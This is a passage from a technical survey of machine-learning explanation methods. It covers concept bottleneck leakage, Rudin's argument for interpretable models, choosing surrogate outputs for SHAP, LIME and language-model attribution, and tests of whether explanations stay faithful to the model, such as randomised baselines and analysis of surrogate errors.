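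An obvious remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on two artificial datasets whose concepts had nothing to do with the answer, and accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, as it should. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats such models as free of leakage by definition, provided the concept part is trained separately from the task. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal a lot about an image.

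A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated how much more information about the answer a predicted concept contains than the true concept does. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052 and a design called ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM scored so low because it predicted the answer from the image and did not use the concepts.

### How much the bird concepts explain

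In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the concepts a human annotator had recorded for each photograph in CUB, the set of bird photographs that most of this research relies on. The best classifier named the right species 37.5 per cent of the time, whereas papers on concept bottleneck models commonly report over 70 per cent.

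The training labels are part of the explanation. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues had given every photograph of a species the same concepts, by majority vote. Those labels match what the annotator recorded for the individual photograph in only about 82 per cent of cases. Mismatches often occur because the bird's legs or tail are out of sight. A model that predicted only what each picture showed would therefore score about 82 per cent on concepts. The models that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the majority labels scored about 95 per cent, which was possible only by using cues to the species to predict features the picture didn't show.

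Further tests support this. When each concept score could depend only on a small patch of the photograph, the species could be predicted from the scores with only 43 per cent accuracy, down from 72 per cent. Even then, the patch that decided a concept about the bird's body was in the right place only 18 per cent of the time, and was usually on the head, which is the best guide to the species. Saralajew and colleagues also tested a concept embedding model, a variant that passes a vector for each concept to its second part instead of one number. Blurring the relevant part of the bird lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19 per cent of cases. A user could not have told from the concept scores why the prediction had changed.

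The 37.5 per cent is not a strict ceiling, because a single crowd worker labelled each photograph, with mistakes, and a network can detect shades of colour that a yes-or-no label leaves out. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage is harmless, or even necessary, when the concepts are incomplete. That is reasonable if the user only wants to identify the species, but leakage is a serious fault in a model used for importance scores, because the score for "brown wing" may actually reflect the shape of the head.

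### Concepts proposed by language models

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so newer versions use a language model to list them. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) used lists that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had generated from the class names. A second model, trained on images and text together, scored how well each concept matched each image. Tapli and colleagues compared the resulting bottleneck models with a linear classifier that used the same image features directly. They also tried distillation, in which the bottleneck model is trained partly to imitate that classifier.

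| Task | Direct classifier | Bottleneck | Bottleneck with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds of object | 91.3% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| 365 kinds of place | 47.3% | 33.6% | 35.4% |

With the best image features they tried, the gap on the object task almost vanished, at 96.1 per cent against 96.6.

High accuracy proves little here, however. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and a common type of bottleneck model still classified over 85 per cent of the objects correctly. A list of terms from Roman law worked just as well. In this design, the concept scores are a matrix $W_c$ times the image features $h$, and the answer is another matrix $W_f$ times the concept scores. Two matrices in a row are equivalent to one:

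$$W_f\,(W_c\,h)=(W_fW_c)\,h=W\,h$$

With enough concepts, training can set $W_f$ so that $W$ is whatever matrix works best, regardless of the names attached to the middle step.

Putting a nonlinear step into the concept part prevents this shortcut. With that change, using random strings as concepts reduced accuracy on the objects by roughly 25 points. Accuracy was still far above the 1 per cent expected from guessing among 100 classes, so the meaningless concepts must still have been carrying a great deal of information. Tapli and colleagues say their distilled models also need checking for leakage.

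*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests models by replacing their concept scores with the true values, which should help a model that relies on what the concepts mean. The replacement raised accuracy for three designs but sharply lowered it for the label-free bottleneck, which uses concept lists written by GPT-3.

### Replacing units inside a language model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built a stand-in for the inner workings of a language model. They replaced its neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things, with millions of learned features that are easier to recognise. On test prompts that an 18-layer model had completed correctly but without great confidence, the replacement chose the same next token (a word or part of one) half the time. To analyse a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever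 the features fail to reproduce, as an explicit error term, which makes the outputs match exactly. The error terms get their own scores in the final diagram, so a reader can see how much of the prediction is unexplained. The residual in TRIM also restores lost detail, but it gets no score. Because the stand-in may still reach the same output by different steps, Ameisen and colleagues altered features and checked whether the model responded as the diagram predicted. It generally did, with some exceptions. A later critique, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, argues that training for sparsity favours features that skip intermediate steps, so a two-step calculation can appear to have only one.

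### Rudin's case for using a readable model outright

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build a readable model from the start, instead of explaining a black box afterwards, when a decision can seriously harm someone, as in bail, parole or medicine.

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the black box everywhere, people could use the explanation and throw the black box away. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and nobody knows which. It may also use features that the black box does not. Her example is a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race, so a stand-in based on race could imitate the predictions well. It could then falsely suggest that the model used race, which is the same mistake as crediting income with the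 effect of debt.

Rudin's argument is strongest against stand-ins that imitate a whole model. Scores for a single prediction can be exact without replacing the model, as the loan applicant's scores for income and debt were. But that example also supports Rudin's argument, because once someone has worked out that the model is $3u-2v$, the lender might as well use that formula.

Rudin's other main claim is that readable models need not be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to predict reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules was about as accurate. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. The length of the COMPAS form also makes errors likely. If people mistype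 1 per cent of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent, while understanding the results and reworking the data improved it significantly.

She therefore suggests a rule that nobody may use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

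The usual reply is that some tasks have no readable features that give equal accuracy. Rudin concedes that such a task might exist among high-stakes decisions, but she had not come across one. Her claim about accuracy also applies mainly to tables whose columns already mean something. SAFE ML gives the claim some support on such tables, although the black box still performed clearly better on two of the five regression datasets.

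For images, the results are mixed. The knee x-ray results support Rudin: the decision matters, radiologists already had a standard list of concepts, and using it did not reduce accuracy. The results for 365 kinds of place support the reply, since the bottleneck models scored 12 to 14 points lower. These results show that a gap can exist, but naming a place or a bird is not a high-stakes decision, so they don't establish a gap where Rudin's rule would apply.

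The jet example gives some support to both sides. A readable quantity did close the gap, but physicists had studied the problem for years without considering it, and they found it by training a black box and searching for the information it used. Rudin accepts this use of black boxes as tools for discovery.

Leakage weakens the evidence that readable models can match black boxes on images. A bottleneck model may match a black box because its concept scores carry information that their names do not describe. If so, the published gap understates how much accuracy is lost by using only readable features. Leakage would also create a loophole in Rudin's rule. A company could present a highly accurate bottleneck model with sensible concept names, and a regulator who compared only accuracy would have to accept it, even if random strings would have worked nearly as well as those names.

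## Replacing outputs that people cannot read

An importance score is a share of the model's output, so readers need to understand that output as well as the inputs. Scores of +3 for income and −4 for debt are of little use to a loan applicant who doesn't know what the model's output of −1 measures. Many classifiers output log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is a probability. If the loan model's output were the log-odds of repayment, −1 would mean a 27 per cent chance.

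Other outputs are harder to read. An anomaly detector returns a score with no natural unit. A face-recognition network returns an embedding, a robot's controller returns a motor command for every joint, a planning program may return a route with hundreds of road segments, and a language model returns text. Apart from the anomaly score, none of these outputs is a single number. LIME and SHAP explain a single number in terms of the input features, so someone must first choose which number to explain.

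To build a surrogate output, a developer chooses a question that the reader wants answered and writes a function $q$ that computes the answer, as a number, from the model's output. The importance method then explains the composed function

$$h(x)=q\bigl(f(x)\bigr)$$

which runs the original model and applies $q$ to the result. If the inputs are unreadable too, an inverse map can go in front, giving $q(f(T^{-1}(s)))$. Some possible choices are:

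| Model's output | Reader's question | Surrogate output |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of repayment | How likely is repayment? | Probability of repayment |
| Anomaly score | How unusual is this payment? | Share of past payments with a lower score |
| Face embedding | Does this person match the passport? | Similarity to the passport photograph's embedding |
| Motor commands | Will the robot's hand reach the cup? | Distance from hand to cup one second later |
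| Delivery route | Does the van avoid the city centre? | Kilometres driven in the centre |
| Written answer | Is the answer hostile? | Toxicity score from a classifier |

Some of these functions require their own models. For example, predicting where the robot's hand will be requires a simulator, and the simulator's errors carry over into the explanation.

### How the choice of number can reverse the ranking

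Suppose a lender's model predicts the log-odds of repayment from an applicant's income and payment record. Half of all applicants have a high income, five in six have a clean record, and the two are independent. The lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above one half.

| Income | Record | Log-odds | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Clean | 5 | 0.993 | Approve |
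| Low | Clean | 1 | 0.731 | Approve |
| High | Past default | −1 | 0.269 | Reject |
| Low | Past default | −5 | 0.007 | Reject |

For an applicant with a high income and a clean record, the Shapley values depend on the number they divide up:

| Surrogate output | Average over applicants | This applicant | Score for income | Score for record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2 | 5 | +2 | +1 |
| Probability | 0.741 | 0.993 | +0.131 | +0.121 |
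| Decision (1 = approve) | 0.833 | 1 | 0 | +0.167 |

In log-odds, income is twice as important as the record for this applicant. A high income adds 4 compared with a low one, and since half of applicants have a high income, it puts this applicant 2 above the average. A clean record adds 6 but is so common that it puts the applicant only 1 above the average. For the decision, income doesn't matter, because the lender approves everyone with a clean record and rejects everyone else.

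All three explanations are exact. An applicant who asks why the lender said yes needs the decision scores, while a manager who sets interest rates by risk needs the probability scores. Converting finished scores from one scale to another does not work. Putting +2 and +1 through the formula that turns log-odds into probabilities gives 0.88 and 0.73, which add up to 1.61 instead of 0.252.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, derived Shapley values for the same three outputs in logit and probit models, two standard formulas for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. With two independent, normally distributed features, the most important feature and even the sign of a score could depend on which output was explained. If both features are exactly average and a yes is more likely than not, both log-odds scores are zero but the probability and decision scores are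 positive. Learning that a value is average rules out extreme values, and here the low extremes would have lowered the probability more than the high ones would have raised it. Decision scores jump at the threshold, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can get very different explanations.

Probabilities close to 0 or 1 can hide a feature's effect. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) studies language models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. If two words both support an answer, deleting one might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 while the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. In tests with planted rules, log-odds scores detected pairs of words better than probability scores did when either word was enough for the answer, but worse when the answer required both. On ordinary text,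 log-odds scores had no consistent advantage, so there is little reason to prefer them for readers who find probabilities easier to understand.

### Describing plans by their main features

In *Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization*, Goerigk, Hartisch and colleagues (2024) describe a plan by a few high-level features instead of in full. One example is finding the fastest route across Chicago, on a network of 538 junctions and 1,308 road segments. They divide the city into eleven districts and replace the list of roads with a short, ordered list of districts to cross. In a budgeting example, they replace the list of approved projects with the amount to spend on each category of project.

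Many plans fit one such description, and Goerigk and colleagues call the whole set a meta-solution. They do not compute importance scores. Instead, they replace the planning program with a small decision tree that asks one or two questions about the situation, such as the day and the time, and ends in a meta-solution. The user then works out the details. For $N$ training situations $w_1,\dots,w_N$, the best tree $a$ is the one that achieves

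$$\min_{a}\;\sum_{j=1}^{N}\;\min_{y\,:\,q(y)=a(w_j)} c(w_j,y)$$

where $y$ is a complete plan, $c$ is its cost and $q(y)$ is its description, here a list of features instead of one number. The inner minimum assumes that the user always finds the cheapest plan that fits the description.

For Chicago, Goerigk and colleagues used ten traffic situations to build trees with up to four possible recommendations, then tested them on 1,000 others. On their scale, 0 means no better than using one fixed route for every situation, and 1 means matching the fastest route every time. In the test, the tree that recommended districts scored 0.86 and the tree that recommended complete routes scored 0.40. Their scores on the ten training situations were close, at 0.95 and 0.90, so the complete routes were probably overfitted to those ten.

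However, much of the advantage comes from assuming that the user navigates perfectly. On artificial road grids with 81 junctions, trees with four recommendations scored 0.52 when every junction was its own district, 0.88 with nine districts and 1.00 with one. A single district allows every route and so gives the user no guidance, but it still gets a perfect score under this assumption. Goerigk and colleagues did not test the trees on people. They accept that the features must suit the user's knowledge, since a courier could work from district names but a tourist arriving at the airport would probably need an exact route.

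### Reducing generated text to a number

LIME and SHAP also need a numerical output to attribute a language model's answer to parts of the prompt. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2024) introduced MExGen, which uses functions called scalarizers to turn the model's output text into numbers. MExGen runs a version of LIME or SHAP that switches parts of the prompt, such as sentences, on and off. It can then divide the most important sentences into phrases or words and repeat the process, which reduces the number of model runs needed for long documents.

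If the model's token probabilities are available, the number can be the average log probability of the original answer:

$$S(x)=\frac1\ell\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p\bigl(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\,x\bigr)$$

where $x$ is the altered prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_\ell$ are the tokens of the original answer. The model does not write anything new. The formula measures how likely it would have been to write the same answer again. Suppose an answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, so that $S=-0.458$. If deleting a sentence from the prompt halves the first probability to 0.4, $S$ falls to −0.805, a drop of 0.347.

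Many commercial models return only text. For these, MExGen compares the model's answer to each altered prompt with its original answer. The resulting score can be the similarity of the two answers' embeddings, or BERTScore, which compares the texts token by token. It can also be the log-odds, according to another model, that the original answer implies the new one. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit that includes MExGen, also provides measures of whether a new answer contradicts the original or is preferable to it.

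These measures give related but different explanations. For one model's news summaries, the importance rankings from BERTScore and from a measure based on a separate summarisation model had an average rank correlation of 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings. For another model's answers to questions, the correlation was 0.83. The rankings from log probability were clearly different from those from the text-only measures.

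Monteiro Paes and colleagues also deleted the highest-scoring parts of each document and recorded the effect on three of the measures. Explanations based on log probability did well on all three, so the researchers recommend using it when it is available. But in a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more thought that the BERTScore explanations reflected how the model had produced its summary. Because the participants were judging highlighted text, the survey is better evidence of which explanations look convincing than of which are faithful to the model.

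Even for a single token, the explanation can depend on how the token's probability is expressed. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to a model's answers to 120 questions, scoring the prompt three times for each answer token: for the token's logit (the number the network computes before converting its outputs to probabilities), its log probability and its probability. The rank correlations between the three sets of scores were only 0.47 to 0.62, and any two sets shared roughly half of their top five prompt tokens.

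The lowest correlation was between log probability and probability, even though one always rises with the other. Their gradients are proportional at any single point, but integrated gradients averages gradients along a path on which the probability changes, so the two scales weight parts of the path differently.

The number may also explain a single word when the reader wants to understand the whole answer. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words already written help to predict "noir", so they receive much of the attribution, although a reader probably wants to know that "noir" came from "black". In the experiment, the model's own earlier tokens received 29 per cent of the attribution and the question only 25 per cent. These figures explain the prediction of the next token, not the whole answer, so it would be a mistake to conclude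 from them that the question hardly mattered.

Other surrogate outputs measure one property of the answer. In *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025) collected 240 prompts designed to draw out gender stereotypes, each ending with "You are a woman" or "You are a man". They scored each word in a prompt by how much it affected the answer's similarity to a target text. The gender word ranked first nearly twice as often when the target was "woman" or "man" as when it was the original answer.

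Amara and colleagues found the influence they were looking for when they asked the narrower question, but their test makes this result more likely because an answer can resemble the word "woman" simply by mentioning women, whether or not it contains a stereotype. In a test on film reviews, targeting the sentiment did not help. Deleting the word ranked highest for sentiment changed a classifier's sentiment probability by 0.193 for one model and 0.227 for another, compared with 0.252 and 0.253 for the word ranked highest for the original answer.

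Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, measure toxicity, sentiment or political leaning with a separate classifier and treat the language model and the classifier as one system. They then look for words or sentences in the prompt that change the classifier's result when masked. This requires a good classifier, because its mistakes affect the explanations. If the classifier marks any mention of religion as toxic, the method may identify the word "mosque" in a prompt as the cause of toxicity in a harmless answer.

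Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different numbers. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, worked out which properties of Shapley values still hold when this happens. The scores are guaranteed to add up only if each payoff $v(S)$ stays the same throughout the calculation, and it may change if the model writes a new answer each time. Storing one result for each group of features and reusing it ensures that the scores add up, though a second run could still give different scores. Goethals and colleagues suggest explaining the probability that a prompt produces an answer with the property, which takes repeated runs to estimate.

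### Effects that the surrogate output hides

An explanation cannot account for what its surrogate output leaves out. If a feature changes the model's output but never changes $q(f(x))$, its Shapley value is zero. Income scored zero for the lender's decision, although a high income raised the probability of repayment from 73 to 99 per cent among applicants with a clean record. If a developer uses politeness as the surrogate output for a chatbot's medical advice, a line in the prompt that doubles the recommended dose will score zero as long as the wording stays equally polite.

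Coarse measures also hide partial effects. *RepoShapley* (2026) scores pieces of retrieved code by how much they help a language model complete a program. Log probability worked better than counting exact matches, because exact matching gives no credit to code that brings the model closer to the right completion without producing a perfect match.

When surrogate features leave out information that affects the model's output, the explanation cannot predict some of the variation in that output. Leaving information out of a surrogate output causes no such prediction error. For example, the scores can add up exactly to the politeness of the medical advice, and a surrogate model can predict that politeness perfectly, while neither shows that the dose has changed.

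A developer can reduce the loss by explaining several quantities. *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for crediting the sources behind an answer, has a language model break the answer into key points and rate each source's relevance to each point. Covering more of the answer this way requires computing more numbers, and it gives the reader more to study if the explanation shows them separately.

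## Checking that the explanation is still about the model

Once a developer has chosen surrogate features, someone has to check that the scores still describe the original model. An explanation can pass most of the six main tests for this and still mislead its reader.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Convert a case to surrogate features and back, then rerun the model | The maps keep what the model needs | Wrong names |
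| Predict the model's output for unseen cases | The explanation fits on average | Rare cases that it gets badly wrong |
| Repeat the analysis with random features or a randomised model | The fit is not an artefact of the method | Features that merely correlate with the ones the model uses |
| Explain a model whose workings the tester already knows | The method can find the right answer | Failures on the real model |
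| Change one surrogate feature in a real case and rerun the model | The model responds to that feature | Features that back each other up, and side effects of the change |
| Ask people to predict the model or spot its faults | The explanation helps its readers | The reason it helped |

### Rebuilding the input

When an inverse map exists, the first test is to compare the model's outputs for the original and rebuilt cases, $f(x)$ and $f(T^{-1}(T(x)))$. The rebuilt case's appearance is a poor guide to whether the outputs match, since even a blurred X-ray may get the same prediction as the original.

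The round trip that starts from the surrogate features needs checking too. A tester edits the surrogate features, applies the inverse map, and then applies the forward map to the result. If the edit added glasses to a face, the final features should show the glasses and no other change, such as an increase in age.

Neither round-trip conversion can show whether the surrogate features are named correctly. The loan model's inputs convert to income and debt and back without loss, and they would still do so if a developer had swapped the two labels.

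### Predicting unseen cases

To measure fidelity, a tester compares the surrogate model $g$ with the original model $f$ on cases that played no part in fitting $g$. The usual measure is the share of the variance in the model's predictions that $g$ reproduces:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\bigl(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i\bigl(f(x_i)-\bar f\bigr)^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the model's average prediction. A high average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a lender's model computes

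$$f=r-5h$$

where $r$ is a score based on income and debt, and $h$ is 1 for the 2 per cent of applicants who live in one particular district and 0 for everyone else. The score $r$ has a normal distribution with a mean and a standard deviation of 2.1, whatever the district, and the lender approves anyone whose output is above zero. The surrogate features are income and debt, so the best surrogate model can recover $r$ exactly but contains nothing about the district.

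The variance of $r$ is 2.1² = 4.41, and the variance of $5h$ is 5² × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.49. The surrogate model therefore reproduces 4.41 out of 4.90, or 90 per cent, of the total variance. Its prediction is $r-0.1$, because the penalty averages 0.1 over all applicants.

| | Other districts | The one district |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants | 98% | 2% |
| Error in the predicted output | 0.1 | 4.9 |
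| Applicants the model approves | 84% | 8% |
| Applicants the surrogate model would approve | 83% | 83% |

The surrogate model also matches about 97 per cent of the lender's decisions, but the tenth of the variance it fails to explain contains all of the discrimination. Someone in the district with $r=4$ has an output of −1 and gets no loan, while the explanation implies an output of 3.9 and a comfortable approval.

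Examining the surrogate model's largest errors is more useful than demanding a higher $R^2$, and so is comparing its errors between groups, including groups that do not appear among the surrogate features. In this example the large errors would all be close to 4.9, and the applicants concerned would all live in the district. The test set has to be big enough to include some of them, because a random sample of 100 applicants has a 13 per cent chance of including none. A higher $R^2$ would not solve the problem, because if the district held only 0.2 per cent of applicants, the surrogate model would reproduce 99 per cent of the variance and the lender would still treat those applicants just as harshly.

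### When the model's owner chooses the cases

A company with something to hide can exploit the choice of cases. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, imagine a bank that lends only to elves who earn more than 10 coins and never to ogres. A regulator requires the bank to publish a short decision tree that imitates its decisions, but lets the bank choose the sample for fitting the tree. The bank picks ten creatures:

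| | Elves | Ogres |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 coins | 3, all approved | 2, all refused |
| Less than 10 coins | 3, all refused | 2, all refused |

The standard fitting procedure starts with the question that best separates approvals from refusals. It measures how mixed a group is by its Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of approvals and refusals. The index is 0 when every decision in the group is the same and 0.5 when the decisions are evenly split. If the tree splits on salary first, the high earners score 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48 and the low earners score 0. Each group holds half the creatures, so the average weighted by group size is 0.24. If it splits on species first, the six elves score 0.5 and the ogres score 0, for a weighted average of 0.30. The tree starts with salary because that split has the lower average.

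Wilhelm and Zweig proved a general rule for banks like this one, which approve only applicants with a favourable value for every attribute. If the attributes are independent, the one with the smallest share of favourable values comes first in the tree. The bank can therefore move species down the tree by filling its sample with elves. If the regulator keeps only the first question, the tree approves everyone who earns more than 10 coins. This shortened tree does not include species, but it matches the bank's decisions for eight of the ten creatures.

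Letting the regulator choose the sample only partly solves the problem. If 20 per cent of the regulator's sample are ogres and the bank uses three attributes, it can approve almost 0.8³, or 51 per cent, of the sample and still keep species at the bottom of the tree. A subtler bank might approve every high earner and no low earner, and discriminate only among medium earners. With equal numbers of elves and ogres, medium earners can make up half the sample without species becoming the first question in the tree. The bank would then refuse half of all ogres the loans it gives to elves on the same pay.

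This kind of manipulation passes fidelity tests, because the full tree reproduces every decision, but comparing approval rates between groups can expose it. In the bank's own sample, three of six elves got loans and no ogre did. Wilhelm and Zweig recommend this check, though it works only for groups that someone thinks to compare. They expect their approach to extend to other surrogate models, but their proofs cover only decision trees.

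### Random features and randomised models

How good an $R^2$ of 50 per cent is depends on what meaningless features would achieve. On the cases used for fitting, $k$ columns of noise explain, on average, $k/(n-1)$ of the variance in $n$ predictions, so 40 columns would explain an average of 20 per cent of the variance in 201 predictions. Measuring $R^2$ on unseen cases removes this effect.

A more demanding baseline uses random weighted sums of the raw inputs, which carry information about each case. For a linear model with $p$ independent, standardised inputs, $k$ such sums reproduce an average of $k/p$ of the variance in its output, even on unseen cases. Fifty random sums of 100 inputs would therefore reproduce about half of it. If 50 named concepts did no better, their fit would not be evidence for the names. The concept bottleneck models that classified images well with random strings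 as concepts had this problem.

A tester can also keep the features and randomise the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing the fish photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for chance. The paper argues that an explanation of a neural network is also a statistical estimate, so it needs a margin of error and a comparison with a network that cannot contain the proposed mechanism.

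The proposed test applies the same explanation method to $B$ copies of the network with random internal numbers and records how well each explanation fits. If $T$ is the fit for the real network and $T_b$ the fit for copy $b$, the p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

where # counts the copies that do at least as well as the real network. With 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so even a small number of copies can be enough to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold.

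The researchers applied this test to BERT, a language model. They trained linear classifiers to predict from each layer's activations whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. On 1,000 sentences, the classifiers for every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from classifiers trained on 100 randomised copies of BERT. A classifier can use the information about the input words that remains in a random network's activations. For identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the randomised copies.

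A third experiment used place names and another language model, Pythia-160m. The model's initial representation of the words already predicted latitude and longitude with an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Passing it through randomised layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's final layers predicted location clearly better than the randomised ones, so training had helped, but by much less than the trained model's full improvement over guessing.

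The same check would suit the explanations of the celebrity-face classifier, in which heavy make-up had positive scores. If make-up got similar scores for a randomised classifier, those scores would come from the photographs or the explanation method. Passing the check would still not prove that the classifier uses make-up, since a correlated feature can also score higher than a random one.

Some explanation methods give different scores each time they run, so any change in an explanation should also be compared with this variation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured the variation while testing the effect of dividing a numerical feature into ranges. The division changed between 0.8 and 5.8 per cent of predicted classes, but it substantially changed the SHAP scores for a large majority of cases. The order of importance hardly changed. For LIME, running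 the explanation again changed the order more than dividing the feature did, so someone comparing one LIME explanation from before the division with one from after it could have mistaken noise for an effect.

### Known answers about the model and about the data

A method's scores are easiest to judge when the tester has built the model and knows what it uses. Earlier examples include the rule that counted white pixels and the classifiers limited to ten words. Success on such models shows that a method can work, though real models are usually more complicated. In two recent studies, the researchers instead used their knowledge of how the data arose, but they did not know what the trained models had learned from it.

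*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME. In 42 per cent of them, the researchers used explanations of a model to draw conclusions about the world, such as which phone features customers prefer. Another 15 per cent used ambiguous wording.

To test how reliable such conclusions are, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applications with ten features and a linear rule for approval. They trained a neural network that predicted 86 per cent of the decisions correctly, then compared SHAP and LIME explanations of its predictions for 100 applicants with the rule's true effects. SHAP did no better than random numbers at giving the direction of an effect or the order of importance. It gave one married applicant a negative score for being married, although marriage made approval more likely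 in the simulation. LIME did better than SHAP but still poorly. In 100 more simulated datasets, with independent features and no noise, SHAP generally gave the wrong sign more often than the right one when there were more than 20 features.

Much of this failure comes from using SHAP scores to judge the direction of a feature's effect, which they don't measure. Even in a linear model, a SHAP score depends on both the feature's coefficient and how far its value is from average, so the score and the coefficient can have opposite signs. In the earlier loan model, debt has a coefficient of −2, so an applicant whose debt is one standard deviation below average gets a score of +2. That score is correct, because the low debt helped, but someone who reads it as the effect of debt will conclude that borrowing more would help the application. If half the applicants have below-average debt, the score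 has the same sign as the coefficient only half the time.

In a linear model, dividing each score by the feature's distance from its average gives the feature's coefficient. When Ragodos and colleagues did this for their neural network, the average rank correlation with the true order of importance rose from near zero to about 0.6. The remaining errors could come from the explanation method or from the network, since different formulas can give almost the same predictions. The explanations were not fully correct even for a network with an AUC of 0.99. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use explanations to suggest hypotheses about the data and then test those hypotheses by other means.

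Cickovic and Serafino, in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, compared four popular explanation methods. They created two kinds of dataset, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one kind and had a median absolute correlation of about 0.20 in the other. The outcome was always a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network, then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots (which show how the average prediction varies with one feature) and permutation importance (which measures how much accuracy a model loses when a feature's values are shuffled).

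Over 500 runs, the rankings agreed almost perfectly with the true order when the features were independent. With correlated features, the median rank correlations were typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and the correlation was negative in some runs. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten. SHAP did much better on independent features here than in the loan simulation, probably because Cickovic and Serafino judged one overall ranking per run instead of the signs and order of each applicant's scores.

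These results do not show how often the explanations misdescribed the models. If a random forest learns to use the size of a loan where the true formula uses the monthly repayment, an explanation that ranks loan size first would be right about the forest, but this test would count it as an error. Comparing the rankings with what each fitted model does would separate errors in the explanation from differences between the model and the true formula. For the linear regression, a tester could read the fitted coefficients. Cickovic and Serafino suggest reporting scores for groups of related variables, such as "credit behaviour". These groups would be surrogate features, and would help wherever most of the correlation lies within them.

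Even a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate model would not establish how the world works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that accuracy tests compare the model's predictions with real outcomes, while fidelity tests compare the explanation with the model. Neither test examines what produces the outcomes. A barometer can predict storms, but an accurate explanation of how it works would describe its needle and spring, which don't cause storms. To support a claim about causes, a scientist needs something from outside the model, such as an experiment or an established theory.

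### Changing one feature and rerunning the model

The most direct way to check a feature's score is to change the feature in a real case and see whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies. The LIME explanation of the newsgroup classifier passed this test when deleting "Host" and "NNTP" lowered the probability by the sum of their coefficients. Shapley values are averages, so testing them requires checking the payoffs used to compute them instead.

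Canizales (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, criticises existing concept-based methods for either establishing no causal link between a concept and the prediction or testing only one concept at a time. Testing one at a time fails when any one of several features is enough to produce the outcome. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a high income or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. Removing either one alone doesn't change the decision, so neither appears to matter, although removing both would lead to a refusal. Canizales's method erases combinations of concepts and lists the smallest sets that affect the outcome.

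*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyses the same structure inside a network. Two internal units each copy the network's input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that mentions only the first unit reproduces every output, as does one that mentions only the second. Preferring the shortest explanation does not help choose between these two, because they are equally short. Switching on either unit alone when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that both units are connected to the output and that each short explanation is incomplete. The equivalent test for the lender is to take an applicant with neither advantage and add each advantage separately.

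These tests are reliable only if each edit changes just the intended feature, and image editors often change more. The tests also cover only the listed features. In the lending example, changing income and debt would confirm that the model uses both, but would not show that it penalises the district.

### Whether people can use the explanation

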